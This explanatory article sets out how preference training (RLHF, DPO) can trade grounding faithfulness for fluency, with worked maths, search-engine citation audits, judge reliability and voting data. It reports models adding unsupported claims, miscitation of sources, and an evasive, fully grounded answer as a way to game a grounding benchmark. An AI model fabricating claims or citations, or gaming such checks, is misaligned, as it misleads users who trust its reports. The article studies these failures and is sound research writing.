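# Why preference optimization can trade grounding faithfulness for fluency and rule compliance

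## Grounded answers and training on preferences

In grounded generation, a model answers a request using documents supplied with the request, called the context. Examples include summarizing search results, condensing a patient's notes, and answering questions from a company's manual. An answer has grounding faithfulness to the degree that it contains only what the context supports and reports it without distortion. Most language models used for this task have also gone through preference optimization, in which people or other models compare answers and training makes the preferred ones more likely. A rater can prefer an answer because it reads well or follows an instruction, without checking it against the context. This may reduce faithfulness, though in some experiments preference training left it unchanged or improved it.

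Suppose a rater must choose between two answers to the same request. A library has posted a notice that it reopened on 3 May after roof repairs, that it opens from 10 to 6, Tuesday to Saturday, and that books on loan since before the closure are due on 31 May. A borrower gives a model the notice and asks for the main points in a friendly bulleted list. Answer A correctly gives the reopening date, the opening hours and the due date, and adds nothing else, but it is one stiff block of text instead of a list. Answer B is a warm, neat list of four bullets. Three give the same facts as answer A, and the fourth is a promise that there will be no fines for late returns, which the notice doesn't mention.

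### Support, truth and style

The library may well have waived its fines, which would make the promise in B's fourth bullet true but still unfaithful to the notice. Answer A, which is faithful, would be false if the notice gave the wrong due date. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls correct content that is absent from the source "factual hallucination", and allows that it could make a summary better. That defence was weak for the systems of the time. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the information models added to one-sentence news summaries was erroneous. Pretrained models added a higher share of true material, so the error rate for a current model is probably much lower, but the borrower, who has only the notice, still cannot tell which additions to trust.

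*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives a usable test for support. Source passages P support a sentence s if an ordinary listener would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". For example, "According to the notice, old loans are due on 31 May" passes, while the same test rejects "late returns carry no fine". Before applying the test, the annotator works out what the sentence means in context, replacing "he" or "it" with the person or thing in question. The sentence need not copy the source. If a passage gives George Harrison's birth date and the release date of his first solo album, a reader can infer that he was 25 when it came out, so the claim counts as supported. Other inferences are harder to judge. Adding up the running times of three films to get the length of "The Lord of the Rings" trilogy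 takes arithmetic and the outside knowledge that the trilogy consists of those three films. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave source quality and fluency to other measures.

Answers can also be unfaithful in different ways. B's fourth bullet is a fabrication, which Maynez and colleagues call an extrinsic hallucination because it adds to the source. A bullet that moved the due date to 13 May would be an intrinsic hallucination, because it would misstate information the source does contain. Omissions are harder to classify. An answer that drops the due date could cost the borrower money, yet it passes the "according to" test line by line because it contains no unsupported sentence. A summary has to leave things out, so it makes sense to call an omission unfaithful only when it changes what a reader would take the source to mean.

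Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, focus on that kind of failure, where a model suppresses, softens or reverses a claim that is plainly in the source. They define the task as reporting the source even when it is wrong. The model may add that it disagrees, as long as the disclaimer is explicit and separate from the report. The problem is most acute in a knowledge conflict, where the context contradicts what the model learned in training.

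Fluency is how natural and readable a text is, whatever its content. Rule compliance is how well an answer obeys instructions on format, style, policy or safety. Answer B does better on both. Rule compliance and faithfulness overlap, since "use only the notice" is itself an instruction, and a rater who enforced it would reject B. But a rater can spot a missing list much more easily than a single bullet that has no source.

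Some benchmarks therefore score the two separately. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), Jacovi and colleagues give models documents of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and use LLM judges, which are language models that score answers, in two phases. The judges first disqualify any answer that does not fulfil the user's request. They then count an answer as accurate only if the document supports all of it. The judges might disqualify answer A in the first phase and would certainly find answer B inaccurate in the second. The benchmark's second version, in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), keeps the same prompts and updates the judges. Where answers carry citations, auditors can also compute citation recall, the share of statements that their cited sources fully support, and citation precision, the share of citations that support their statement.

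### From imitation to preferences

A newly pretrained model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to answer by imitating example answers one token at a time. SFT raises the probability of whatever the examples contain and has no way to mark an answer as bad.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out what became the standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and used it to build OpenAI's InstructGPT. The team began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 13,000 prompts for which contractors had written example answers. Contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt in a training set of about 33,000. Every pair within a ranking served as one comparison, so nine answers yielded 36. The team used these comparisons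 to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Finally, they trained the language model to produce answers that score well.

To get from comparisons to scores, the usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model of choice:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the request together with its context, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward, a number measuring how good answer $y$ is. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in reward into a probability, so equal rewards give 50%. Training fits $r$ by making the recorded choices as probable as possible.

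The formula uses only the difference between two totals and has no separate term for support, so a sufficiently appealing answer will outscore a supported one despite a fabricated claim if raters accept that trade. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) writes that preference modelling at best compresses a many-sided judgement into one number. That number is also only approximate. In a cross-validation test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models matched the choices of the labelers they had trained on about 72% of the time, and those of new labelers about 70%.

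The reinforcement learning stage then looks for the model that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives answer $y$ to request $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the one that came out of SFT. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over requests from a collection $X$ and over answers that the model itself produces. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the model's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. (The penalty, like the reward, is an average over the requests in $X$.) The positive number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference. InstructGPT's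 builders used an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) to climb this objective. A popular later choice is GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which compares several sampled answers to the same request.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

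The best model's probability for each answer is the reference probability times the exponential of reward over $\beta$, divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ and rearranging gives the divergence between $\pi$ and this distribution, minus $\log Z(x)$, which does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two distributions are equal, so the best model is the one that matches this distribution.

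Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this solution to skip the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the equation for the reward and got

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Put into the Bradley–Terry formula, the awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels, because both answers respond to the same request. Write $s_\theta$ for the part of the reward that survives, with $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$:

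$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The loss then needs nothing except a set $D$ of preference pairs, $|D|$ of them in all:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l) \in D} -\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

In each pair, $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the strongest push on pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The documents enter only as part of $x$. If the label on a pair does not depend on the documents, nothing else in the calculation checks the answers against them.

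Labs have since added stages to the training recipe. Lambert describes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and in some recent cases merging several specialist models into one. Labs still widely use preference pairs, and other models now supply many of the judgements.

### A worked illustration

The two library answers can go through these formulas. All the weights here are invented. Let

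$$\text{reward} = 4 \times \text{fluency} + 2 \times \text{support},$$

with both qualities on a scale from 0 to 1 and the list format left out to keep things simple. Support is the share of an answer's claims that the notice backs, so answer A has 1.0 and answer B, with three good claims out of four, has 0.75. Give A a fluency of 0.5 and B a fluency of 0.9. Then A scores 2.0 + 2.0 = 4.0 and B scores 3.6 + 1.5 = 5.1. The difference is 1.1, and $\sigma(1.1)$ is about 0.75, so raters prefer B about 75% of the time.

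Suppose the reference model produces A for 70% of such requests and B for the other 30%, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The reward difference multiplies the odds of B by $e^{1.1/0.5}$, which is about 9. B rises from 30% to about 79%, and mean support falls from 0.925 to about 0.80. The divergence penalty keeps B from rising further. Producing B every time would give a reward of 5.1 and a penalty of 0.60, for a net 4.50, while the 79% mixture nets 4.61. Raising $\beta$ to 2 limits B to 43%, while lowering it to 0.1 brings B close to 100%. Given many comparisons of these two answers in which B wins 75% of the time, DPO's loss is also lowest when B has a probability of 79%.

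Nobody in this story rewards fabrication. Support counts in an answer's favour, and the reward captures the raters' taste exactly. Support falls because of the rate at which raters trade it for fluency, and changing that rate changes the result:

| Weight on support | Raters who prefer B | Share of B after training | Mean support after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 79% | 0.80 |
| 4 | 65% | 59% | 0.85 |
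| 6.4 | 50% | 30% | 0.925 |
| 10 | 29% | 7% | 0.98 |

Answer B leads by 0.4 on fluency, which has a weight of 4, and trails by 0.25 on support, so A overtakes B only when the weight on support exceeds 4 × 0.4 / 0.25 = 6.4. If B were longer, with twenty claims and still only one false one, its support would be 0.95 and the weight would have to exceed 32. A reward that averages over claims therefore penalizes a single invention in a long answer only slightly, even though it may be the one claim the reader acts on.

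### Three routes to a loss of support

Perhaps the most obvious cause is that raters do not check whether the documents support an answer. That requires going back to the documents, while style is visible at once. A rater who misses the invented promise about fines will treat B as fully supported, score it 5.6, and choose it 83% of the time. Giving support more weight does not help, because this rater sees no difference in support between the answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that overall preference scores under-represent factuality and inconsistency, and that annotators preferred more assertive answers. Assertiveness also distorted the annotators' reports of errors, so asking people to mark mistakes does not fully solve the problem.

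In *RLearner-LLM*, Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026) argue that LLM judges have a similar weakness, since both human and model preferences favour long, polished text and do not measure logical correctness. The instructions to raters also matter. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user when they collected training data, and asked labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. If answers become less faithful because raters do not check whether the sources support them, careful audits should find unsupported claims in answers that raters liked.

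Attentive raters help little when both answers in a pair are fully supported or equally flawed, because the support term then cancels out of the reward difference, whatever its weight. Such pairs are easy to produce, and Lambert describes a common way of building them for instruction following. Developers prompt a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g, prompt it again without that condition, and mark the first poem as chosen. The pair teaches rule compliance and has no source to be faithful to. Lambert also points out that "chosen" means only better than the alternatives shown, all of which may be wrong, and cites work arguing that the difference between the two answers matters more for learning than which models wrote them.

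When the sources support both answers in a preference pair equally well, training on that pair puts no direct pressure on faithfulness, so it may not change. It can also drift, because DPO widens the gap between the chosen and rejected answers and in practice often lowers the probability of both, the rejected one faster. The lost probability has to go to answers that appear in no pair, and those may be less faithful than either. Faithfulness could then decline even though raters never preferred less faithful answers. Adding pairs that differ in support should correct this.

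In the remaining route, a rater checks the documents and sees that an answer is faithful, but rejects it because a rule outranks the source. In the last row of the table, support has a weight of 10 and A beats B by 12.0 to 11.1. If raters take two points off A for repeating something a policy forbids, A drops to 10.0 and they again prefer B 75% of the time. Zahraei and colleagues propose that this happens in safety training, where preference pairs mark faithful summaries of objectionable sources as rejected, so that passing on a bad claim is penalized far more than misreporting the document. They have not isolated this mechanism from the other effects of training.

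The rule should sometimes take precedence over the document. A user who asks whether to drink bleach needs a warning, whatever the document recommends. But if the user asks what the document recommends, an accurate report with a separate disclaimer would follow the rule and stay faithful to the source. If rules cause a loss of faithfulness, the loss should be concentrated in the subjects they cover.

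None of these routes makes the trade inevitable, because each depends on what the raters look at and which pairs they see, and developers can change both. InstructGPT is a partial counterexample. On tasks where the output should contain only information from the input, Ouyang and colleagues found that it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model they had started from. The comparison covers SFT and reinforcement learning together, so it shows that the full training process reduced fabrication on these tasks, but not that the preference stage helped.

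Changing the preference pairs gives more direct evidence. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) swapped the labels wherever the chosen answer was less factual than the rejected one, added invented falsehoods to create clearer contrasts, and gave extra weight to pairs that differed in factuality. When both answers are equally factual, their method reduces to ordinary DPO. On Qwen3-8B, an open model, the hallucination rate fell from 0.424 to 0.084. Their labels mark whether an answer is factual, not whether a document supports it, so the result applies to grounded answers only by analogy.

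Zahraei and colleagues measured how much less faithfully a model summarizes sources that contradict its beliefs than sources that agree with them. They then rebuilt the preference pairs so that faithful summaries of the contradicting sources were the chosen answers, and reran only the DPO stage. The gap shrank from 21.6 to 10.7 percentage points.

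## Four search engines audited in 2023: measuring whether citations support claims

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) asked people to rate prose answers from four commercial search engines and then check whether the cited pages supported them. The engines with more accurate citations tended to get lower ratings for helpfulness. This suggests a tradeoff between support and appeal, but it comes from four early products, and the audit did not cover how their makers had trained them. The rankings are less useful now, but later benchmarks still build on the audit's definitions.

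### Scoring one answer

Liu and colleagues treat each sentence of an answer as one statement. They drop sentences that make no claim about the outside world, such as a question to the user or a remark by the system about itself. Every other sentence needs a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another.

Annotators decide whether a statement is supported using the "according to" test from Rashkin and colleagues' Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) standard. They consider all the pages cited for the statement together.

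Suppose a search engine answers a question about the reopened library with four statements and five citations:

| Statement | Page cited | Does the page support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The library reopened on 3 May. | Library notice | Yes |
| It opens from 10 to 6, Tuesday to Saturday. | Library notice | Yes |
| (same statement) | News story about the roof | No |
| Books on loan since before the closure are due on 31 May. | Library notice | Yes |
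| Late returns carry no fine. | Membership page | No |

Citations fully support three of the four statements, so citation recall is 0.75. Three of the five citations support their statement, so citation precision is 0.60. The news story lowers precision but not recall, because the notice already supports the opening hours.

Both measures are needed because an engine could inflate either one alone. An engine that cited every page on the web for every sentence would have high recall and very low precision. If the engine in the example kept its four sentences but its only citation was to the notice, in the first sentence, precision would rise to 1.0 and recall would fall to 0.25. Liu and colleagues also combine precision and recall in a harmonic mean called citation F1, which is low when either one is low. The original answer has a citation F1 of 0.67.

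Some statements need more than one source. If the notice gave only the opening times and the news story only the days, neither page would fully support the second sentence, though together they would. The audit therefore counts a partly supporting citation when the citations jointly support the whole statement and none of them does so alone:

$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{T_{\text{full}} + T_{\text{part}}}{N}$$

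Here $T_{\text{full}}$ is the number of citations that fully support their statement, $T_{\text{part}}$ is the number of partially supporting citations that qualify under this rule, and $N$ is the total number of citations. In the modified example, recall stays at 0.75 and precision rises to 0.80.

Low citation recall doesn't necessarily mean that an engine fabricated claims, because a sentence without a citation fails even if the engine copied it word for word from a page it had retrieved. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) separates these cases in research reports, using one label for sentences that the underlying material does not fully support and others for supported sentences whose citations are missing or incomplete. Citation recall counts them all as failures. It also treats a sentence with one unsupported detail the same as a wholly invented one, because it is measured by sentence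 rather than by individual claim.

### How the audit worked

The four engines were Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. Liu and colleagues left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which did not provide in-line citations at the time. They put 1,450 queries to each engine between late February and late March 2023, using a new browser session for each query and keeping the first complete response. Of the queries, 700 were historical Google searches from the NaturalQuestions dataset, sorted by the kind of answer Wikipedia offers. The other 750 included open-ended essay questions, debate topics, questions from Reddit and how-to searches. NeevaAI gave no answer to 22.7% of the queries, while the others answered nearly all of them, so the engines' averages cover slightly different sets of questions.

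The team used Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to recruit 34 annotators who had passed a qualification test. An annotator first rated each response on two five-point scales, one for agreement that it was fluent and cohesive and one for agreement that it was a helpful and informative answer. The audit's measure of perceived utility is the average of the second rating. The annotator then removed the sentences that needed no source and compared the rest with the cited pages. The whole process took about four minutes for a response with citations.

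Annotators rated perceived utility before they checked the sources, so the ratings reflect how useful an answer looked before they knew which parts had support. Three people annotated each response in a sample of 250. Pairs of annotators agreed about 82% of the time on whether a citation supported its statement, and 88.5% of the time on fluency after the team reduced the five-point scale to three points.

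| Engine | Fluency (1–5) | Perceived utility (1–5) | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.51 | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |
| Average | 4.48 | 4.50 | 51.5% | 74.5% |

About half the statements lacked full support, and a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to. YouChat, which often gave no citations, scored lowest on both measures of support but highest on both ratings.

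### A correlation across four engines

Liu and colleagues report that citation precision correlates negatively with perceived utility (−0.96) and fluency (−0.84). Citation recall also correlates negatively with perceived utility (−0.53) and fluency (−0.76). Each correlation is based on four pairs of averages, one pair per engine.

These correlations rest on only four search engines. If two quantities are unrelated and normally distributed, their correlation across four cases is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Chance alone would then produce a correlation at least as far from zero as the −0.96 between precision and perceived utility about 4% of the time. For the other three correlations, the figures are 16%, 24% and 47%. Only the first passes the usual 5% threshold, and it is the strongest of the four the team examined.

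The two recall correlations depend entirely on YouChat. Among the other three engines, recall rises with both fluency and perceived utility. The precision result is more robust, since Bing Chat still has the most accurate citations and the lowest ratings when YouChat is excluded.

Sorting the same responses by type of question gives a different picture:

| Type of question | Perceived utility | Citation recall | Citation precision |
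|---|---|---|---|
| Google search with a short answer on Wikipedia | 4.62 | 63.4% | 77.4% |
| Google search with only a long answer there | 4.55 | 53.6% | 74.8% |
| Google search with neither | 4.52 | 53.4% | 73.5% |
| Essay, debate, Reddit and how-to questions | 4.43 | 47.8% | 72.3% |

Across the four groups of questions, perceived utility and support rise together. Four groups are as small a sample as four engines, but they count against the idea that readers generally prefer unsupported answers. The pattern probably reflects how difficult the questions are. When a web page answers the question directly, an engine can both satisfy the user and cite the page. Liu and colleagues suggest much the same for recall, which they think depends on how relevant the retrieved pages are. If there is a trade-off, it lies in how different engines write up the material they find.

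One such difference is how closely the engines copy their sources. Annotators pasted in the sentences from each cited page that supported a statement, and the team measured how closely the statement matched them. Bing Chat scored 44.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences, while the others scored between 22.3 and 30.0. Copied text nearly always has support, but it may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied passages about biological evolution. A reader who marks that answer down is objecting to its irrelevance, and would presumably have been satisfied with a relevant answer that had equally good citations.

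Copying can't explain the whole ranking, though, because Perplexity.ai copied least and still had the second-highest precision. The correlation between BLEU and precision is 0.80, but this is again across four engines and depends heavily on Bing Chat.

The engines may have differed in search results, model instructions and answer length, as well as in training. The audit cannot separate these causes, so it is not evidence that preference optimization made any of the engines less faithful. It does show that ratings like these can be a poor guide to whether citations support claims. Using them as a training reward would have pushed models towards YouChat's answers, although citations fully supported only 11.1% of YouChat's statements.

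### Replacing the annotators

Training can involve many thousands of answers, so four minutes of human work on each is too slow. The ALCE benchmark, by Gao and colleagues, automates the check. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), ALCE treats citation quality as the degree to which the cited passages entail the claims. One text entails another when the second follows from the first, and a classifier trained on natural language inference (NLI) can estimate this.

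For the library answer, such a classifier would take the pages cited for a sentence as the premise and the sentence itself as the conclusion. If the entailment score is high enough, the sentence counts towards recall. To measure precision, the program can test each page alone, or remove one and check whether the rest still support the sentence. The news story adds no support here because the notice alone entails the opening hours.

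The same paper notes that an engine may cite different pages each time it receives the same query, a problem that neither people nor classifiers solve. Work on citation quality has generally treated one response as a reliable measure of the system, and the 2023 audit also kept only one response per query.

Classifiers also make mistakes, especially when a claim rewords its source. "The library is closed on Mondays" is a fair reading of a notice that lists opening hours from Tuesday to Saturday, but a strict classifier may reject it because the notice never mentions Mondays. It might also accept a sentence that repeats the notice almost word for word but changes the due date to 13 May. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) cites AttributionBench, a benchmark on which even a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the task reached a macro-F1 of only 80%. (Macro-F1 averages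 a model's scores on the supported and unsupported cases, so that the more common class does not dominate.) Some of the error may come from the human labels. The paper also cites a comparison of fact-checking models across 14 benchmarks, in which ambiguous annotations substantially changed the models' ranking.

An LLM judge can read a longer document than many older classifiers, and its instructions can explain what counts as support. *The FACTS Leaderboard* compared candidate judges for the second version of FACTS Grounding with human ratings of 320 answers. The human raters had accepted 252 of the answers as grounded and rejected 68. The published precision and recall imply the following counts for the two judges the team chose:

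| Judge | Ungrounded answers it accepted | Grounded answers it rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 of 68 | 42 of 252 | 76% |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 68 | 69 of 252 | 72% |
| Accepting everything | 68 of 68 | 0 of 252 | 79% |

Both judges were right less often than a judge that accepted every answer would have been. They can still be useful because, unlike that judge, they find some errors. The team chose them by macro-F1, on which they score about 65 and accepting every answer scores about 44. But Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half of the ungrounded answers. The benchmark averages the two judges' verdicts, and on these 320 answers the average pass rate would have been 70%, compared with 79% for the human raters. A leaderboard score is therefore not a direct estimate of how many answers people would accept.

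The wording of the judge's instructions adds further noise. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) wrote four rewordings of each standard judge prompt, and human annotators confirmed that the versions described the same task. Five models scored answers with each version, at settings that kept random variation close to zero. The groundedness judge scored from 1 to 5 how faithfully an answer followed from the evidence.

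The team measured agreement between versions with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when the marks always match and about 0 when they match no more often than by chance. For groundedness it averaged 0.69, ranging from 0.55 for GPT-4o to 0.90 for Kimi-K2.5. Repeating an identical prompt gave 0.89. Ten people who worked from the reworded instructions on a mixture of tasks reached 0.80. The groundedness figure probably makes the disagreement look worse than it is, because Fleiss' kappa counts any change in a mark, whether from 5 to 4 or from 5 to 1, as a full disagreement.

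Groundedness was the steadiest criterion that Subasic and colleagues reported for individual judges. Correctness averaged 0.47, and general quality averaged 0.28. Rewording the prompt also changed which model ranked first in several tasks, but the team did not run that test on groundedness. On three datasets with public human ratings, none about groundedness, keeping only the scores that a majority of the prompt versions agreed on brought the judge closer to the human ratings. A consistent judge could still give the same wrong mark under all five versions. All of these judges score one answer at a time, and judges that compare two answers may make other kinds of errors.

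### Supported answers that are no use

An answer that contains very little information can also get a perfect support score. If the search engine had given only its first sentence about the library, with that sentence's one citation, recall and precision would both be 1.0.

FACTS Grounding disqualifies answers that do not fulfil the request, which catches extreme cases of evasion. *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives the example of a user who asks for the main reasons why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The reply, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", is fully grounded in the financial report but gives none of the reasons. Marking such answers as ineligible removes one way to game the benchmark, but it makes the total score less informative, because a low score can come from invented claims, evasive answers or both.

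Smaller omissions are harder to catch. A summary that gives four of five important points probably counts as eligible, even if the fifth would change what the reader does. To detect the gap, a judge needs a list of what the answer should contain, and citation recall and precision are computed without one. They also give no credit for declining to answer when the documents contain no answer. Trust-Score, a measure from later work on training models to cite, does take this into account.

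The best published scores on FACTS Grounding are well short of perfect. In the December 2025 results for the second version, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9%, GPT-5 with 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%. By late March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. Gemini 2.0 Flash was an early leader on the first version with 83.6%, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). Scores from the two versions are not comparable because the second uses different judges and revised instructions.

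In the second version, newer models do not always do better. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost 20 points below GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro on grounding, but beat it by 13 points on questions answered from memory and by 20 on questions that require search. These results do not explain the lower scores, but they suggest that a model can become more knowledgeable without getting better at sticking to a document.

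### Citation support in 2025 and 2026

Search engines have since turned into research agents that run many searches and write long reports. Onweller and colleagues tested 14 models in this role on 130 research queries. Their program extracts each cited sentence, fetches the page, and uses an LLM to judge whether the page is on the right topic and whether it supports the facts in the sentence. They calibrated the verdicts on factual support by reviewing 50 to 100 of them by hand.

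For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of cited pages were on topic. Support for the cited claims was much lower, so a reader who checks only that a link works and is relevant will often miss an unsupported claim. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 76.8% of its cited claims passing the fact check, compared with 48.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 47.7% for GPT-5.4 and 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini. The three open models ranged from 24.4% to 51.4%, and produced a report with valid citations for only 17% to 40% of the queries.

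These figures are not directly comparable with the 74.5% precision of 2023, so they don't show that citations have deteriorated. The reports are longer, the questions are harder, and the scoring is stricter in some ways. Uncertain judgments count as failures. The program also checks each page separately, so a sentence that combines facts from two pages can fail against both, whereas Liu and colleagues would have counted the two pages together. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, so some of the gap between models could come from where they place their citations.

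The amount of searching also affects how well citations support claims. Onweller and colleagues varied the limit on tool calls, meaning the searches and other actions a model may take before it answers. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's fact-check score fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. Links still worked and pages were still on topic more than 92% of the time. Each model was the same at every setting, so training differences cannot explain the drop. The researchers suggest, but have not directly tested, that a model with more material to combine is more likely to mix up which claim came from which source. Audits that compare differently trained models need to hold the amount of searching constant, or they may attribute its effects to training.

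Other tests give very different numbers. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) collects several. On one framework for checking cited pages, accuracy ranges from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a set of 100 tasks drawn from real Perplexity use, the best system scores only 65% for citation quality. In *DeepScholar-Bench* (2025), which tests research synthesis, a search agent built on Claude had the highest citation precision (0.701), and OpenAI's DeepResearch did not exceed 0.50. The human-written texts in that benchmark also scored rather low, and its makers think this is because the measure underestimates how verifiable human writing is. The models' scores may be too low for the same reason.

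How an audit treats partial support can matter more than which model it tests. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations that three models gave in answers to unsolved biomedical questions, counting only citations to papers or records that exist. The cited source fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases and partly supported it in 46.7%, so the reported support rate would be 84% if an audit accepted partial support and 37% if it required full support. The remaining citations pointed to a real source that did not support the claim, and their estimated share was 15.9% with one judge model and 10.6% with another. These wrong citations were not detectably associated with whether the rest of the answer was grounded, so a model may well read its sources correctly and then cite the wrong one.

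## Human readers: votes on search answers and ratings of reading answers

The 2023 audit compared only four engines, too few to tell whether missing support affects people's ratings. Search Arena, a public website where people vote between answers from search-equipped models, offers thousands of comparisons. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that voters favoured answers with more citations, and that irrelevant citations were associated with winning votes about as strongly as supporting ones. A 2024 experiment trained a model on a reward learned from human judgements. The model's wrong answers about a text became more convincing, although a 2026 re-examination has undermined much of that result.

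### Votes between search answers

A visitor to Search Arena types a request, and two anonymous models search the web and answer side by side. The answers carry clickable citations and an expandable list of references. The visitor can vote for either answer, declare a tie, or mark both as bad. They can vote at any time, without opening a source first. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, Miroyan and colleagues collected 24,069 conversations from 11,650 users in 136 countries, with 12,652 votes. The search models came from Perplexity, Google and OpenAI.

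To estimate the effect of citation count, the team added a term to the Bradley–Terry model. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, had already used this method for length and formatting. In simplified form:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma z)$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the overall strengths of the two models, and $z$ measures how far answer A is ahead on citations. Li and colleagues divide each difference by the total for the pair, so a gap of three citations counts for more between three and six than between thirty and thirty-three. Fitting the formula to the votes gives the strengths and $\gamma$, the effect of the extra citations. Because each model has its own strength, a model that cites a lot but is popular for other reasons should not by itself raise $\gamma$.

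For citation count, $\gamma$ was 0.209. If one unit of $z$ is a standard deviation, as is usual for normalized features, an answer with a citation count one standard deviation higher would win about 55% of votes against an otherwise equal answer. The coefficient for length was larger, at 0.334, which corresponds to about 58%. Citation count mattered most for requests that called for analysis and had no significant effect on requests for practical guidance. Models that reason before answering cited fewer sources than similar models without reasoning but still tended to do better, so citation count was far from decisive.

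The team then checked whether the cited pages supported the claims, using about 100 conversations from each of eight kinds of request. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the answers into claims, paired each claim with the page cited for it, and labelled the page as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. Human experts checked a subset of the labels. The coefficient was 0.285 for the number of supporting citations and 0.273 for the number of irrelevant ones, so an answer with a one-unit lead in either would win about 57% of votes. The number of contradicting citations had no significant effect.

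Miroyan and colleagues conclude that users do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. When the team read examples of the irrelevant ones, they found loosely related pages and invented connections, but also claims that went only slightly beyond the source. A voter could easily miss that last kind of mismatch even with the page open.

The votes are also observational, as the team stresses. An answer with more citations may cover more ground, and the published coefficient for citation count does not appear to adjust for length. If voters like thorough answers, supporting and irrelevant citations could both rise with votes even if the citations swayed no one. Each coefficient has its own scale, so nearly equal coefficients do not mean that one irrelevant citation is worth as much as one supporting citation. The votes also partly reflect taste. When three experts reviewed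 100 of them, they agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% for guessing.

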